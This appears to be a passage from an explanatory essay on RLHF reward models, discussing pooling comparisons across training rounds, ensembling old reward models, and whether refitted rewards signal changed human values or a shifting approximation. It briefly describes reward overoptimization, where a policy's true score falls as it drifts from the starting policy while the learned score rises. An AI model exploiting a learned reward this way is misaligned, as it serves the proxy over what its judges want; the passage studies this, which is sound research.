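For reward models, keeping the old comparisons seems worthwhile. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment with four rounds of training, pooled comparisons worked best. In the first round, the policy's true score fell below zero once its KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200, where an average answer is roughly e²⁰⁰ times less likely under the starting policy than under the trained one. By the fourth round, true scores stayed positive even at that distance, and the gap between the learned and true scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

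Pooling has an advantage unrelated to drift, since the pooled dataset is four times as large by the fourth round. Wolf and colleagues tested this by drawing equal samples from every round while keeping the total constant, which did only slightly better than using the latest comparisons alone. So most of the benefit of pooling in this experiment probably came from having more data, rather than from keeping comparisons of earlier policies' outputs.

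Reusing old reward models was less effective than reusing the old comparisons. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or weights of all the models so far did no better than using the newest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the comparisons. Combining old models avoids retraining on all the data, but it also carries over each model's errors on answers outside its training data.

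These measurements compare each reward model with the judge, not with the previous round's reward model, so they show that accuracy increased but not how far the reward models drifted. In one of them, Wolf and colleagues put the learned and true scores on a common scale and compared their distributions, to catch differences that an average would hide. But two reward models can have the same distribution of scores and still rank the answers in opposite orders. The narrowing gap in average scores is better evidence that the reward models improved.

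### What a changed reward shows

A refitted reward model may differ from the old one because people's values changed, because the best approximation of the same values is different on the new data, or because the new comparisons supplied information that the old ones lacked. In most of these experiments a fixed program did the judging, so the fitted rewards changed without any change in values. A change in the fitted reward is therefore not, by itself, evidence that people want something new.

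Real judges' verdicts may change between rounds. A company may hire different people for a later round or rewrite their instructions, and judges who have used an assistant for months may have come to like its style. Showing today's judges some of the old pairs tests this directly. If their verdicts differ from the original ones, the judges' standards or instructions have changed, and we should not expect any fitting method to recover the old reward.

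If the verdicts are the same, the developer can check how well the refitted model predicts the old comparisons. Once judges have seen enough of the confident mushroom answers, a refitted model will score those answers low and can still score the careful ones as before. It fits the old data at least as well as the previous model did, because the old comparisons contained little evidence about how to score the confident answers and the new ones supplied it. This kind of drift doesn't show that a reward model fails to represent values, just as calibrating a thermometer over a wider range doesn't show that it never measured temperature.

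The refitted length model fails the same check. Judges prefer 200-word answers to 100-word answers in 73% of comparisons, but the model's reward of −0.67 per hundred words predicts 34%. Refitting made the model more accurate on the new answers but less accurate on the old ones, which means that this model family can't represent both sets of verdicts and a more flexible model is needed.

Both checks need a control, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models differ even when only the random seed has changed. A developer should therefore refit the model with a new random seed on a fresh sample of the old policy's answers, and count a change as drift only if it is larger than the difference between the original model and this refitted one.

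Only the case of a shifting approximation supports the sceptical argument. Neither 0.31 nor −0.67 describes what the judges want, and which one a company gets depends on which policy wrote the answers. Still, each number gives the right direction of change for the policy whose answers it was fitted to. A policy that mostly writes 100 or 200 words should write more, and one that mostly writes 400 should write less. Both directions follow from one unchanging set of scores, so the drift does not show that the judges had no stable values. It shows that the fitted reward described which way to move from where the policy was, and a policy that follows such a reward far enough will need a new one.
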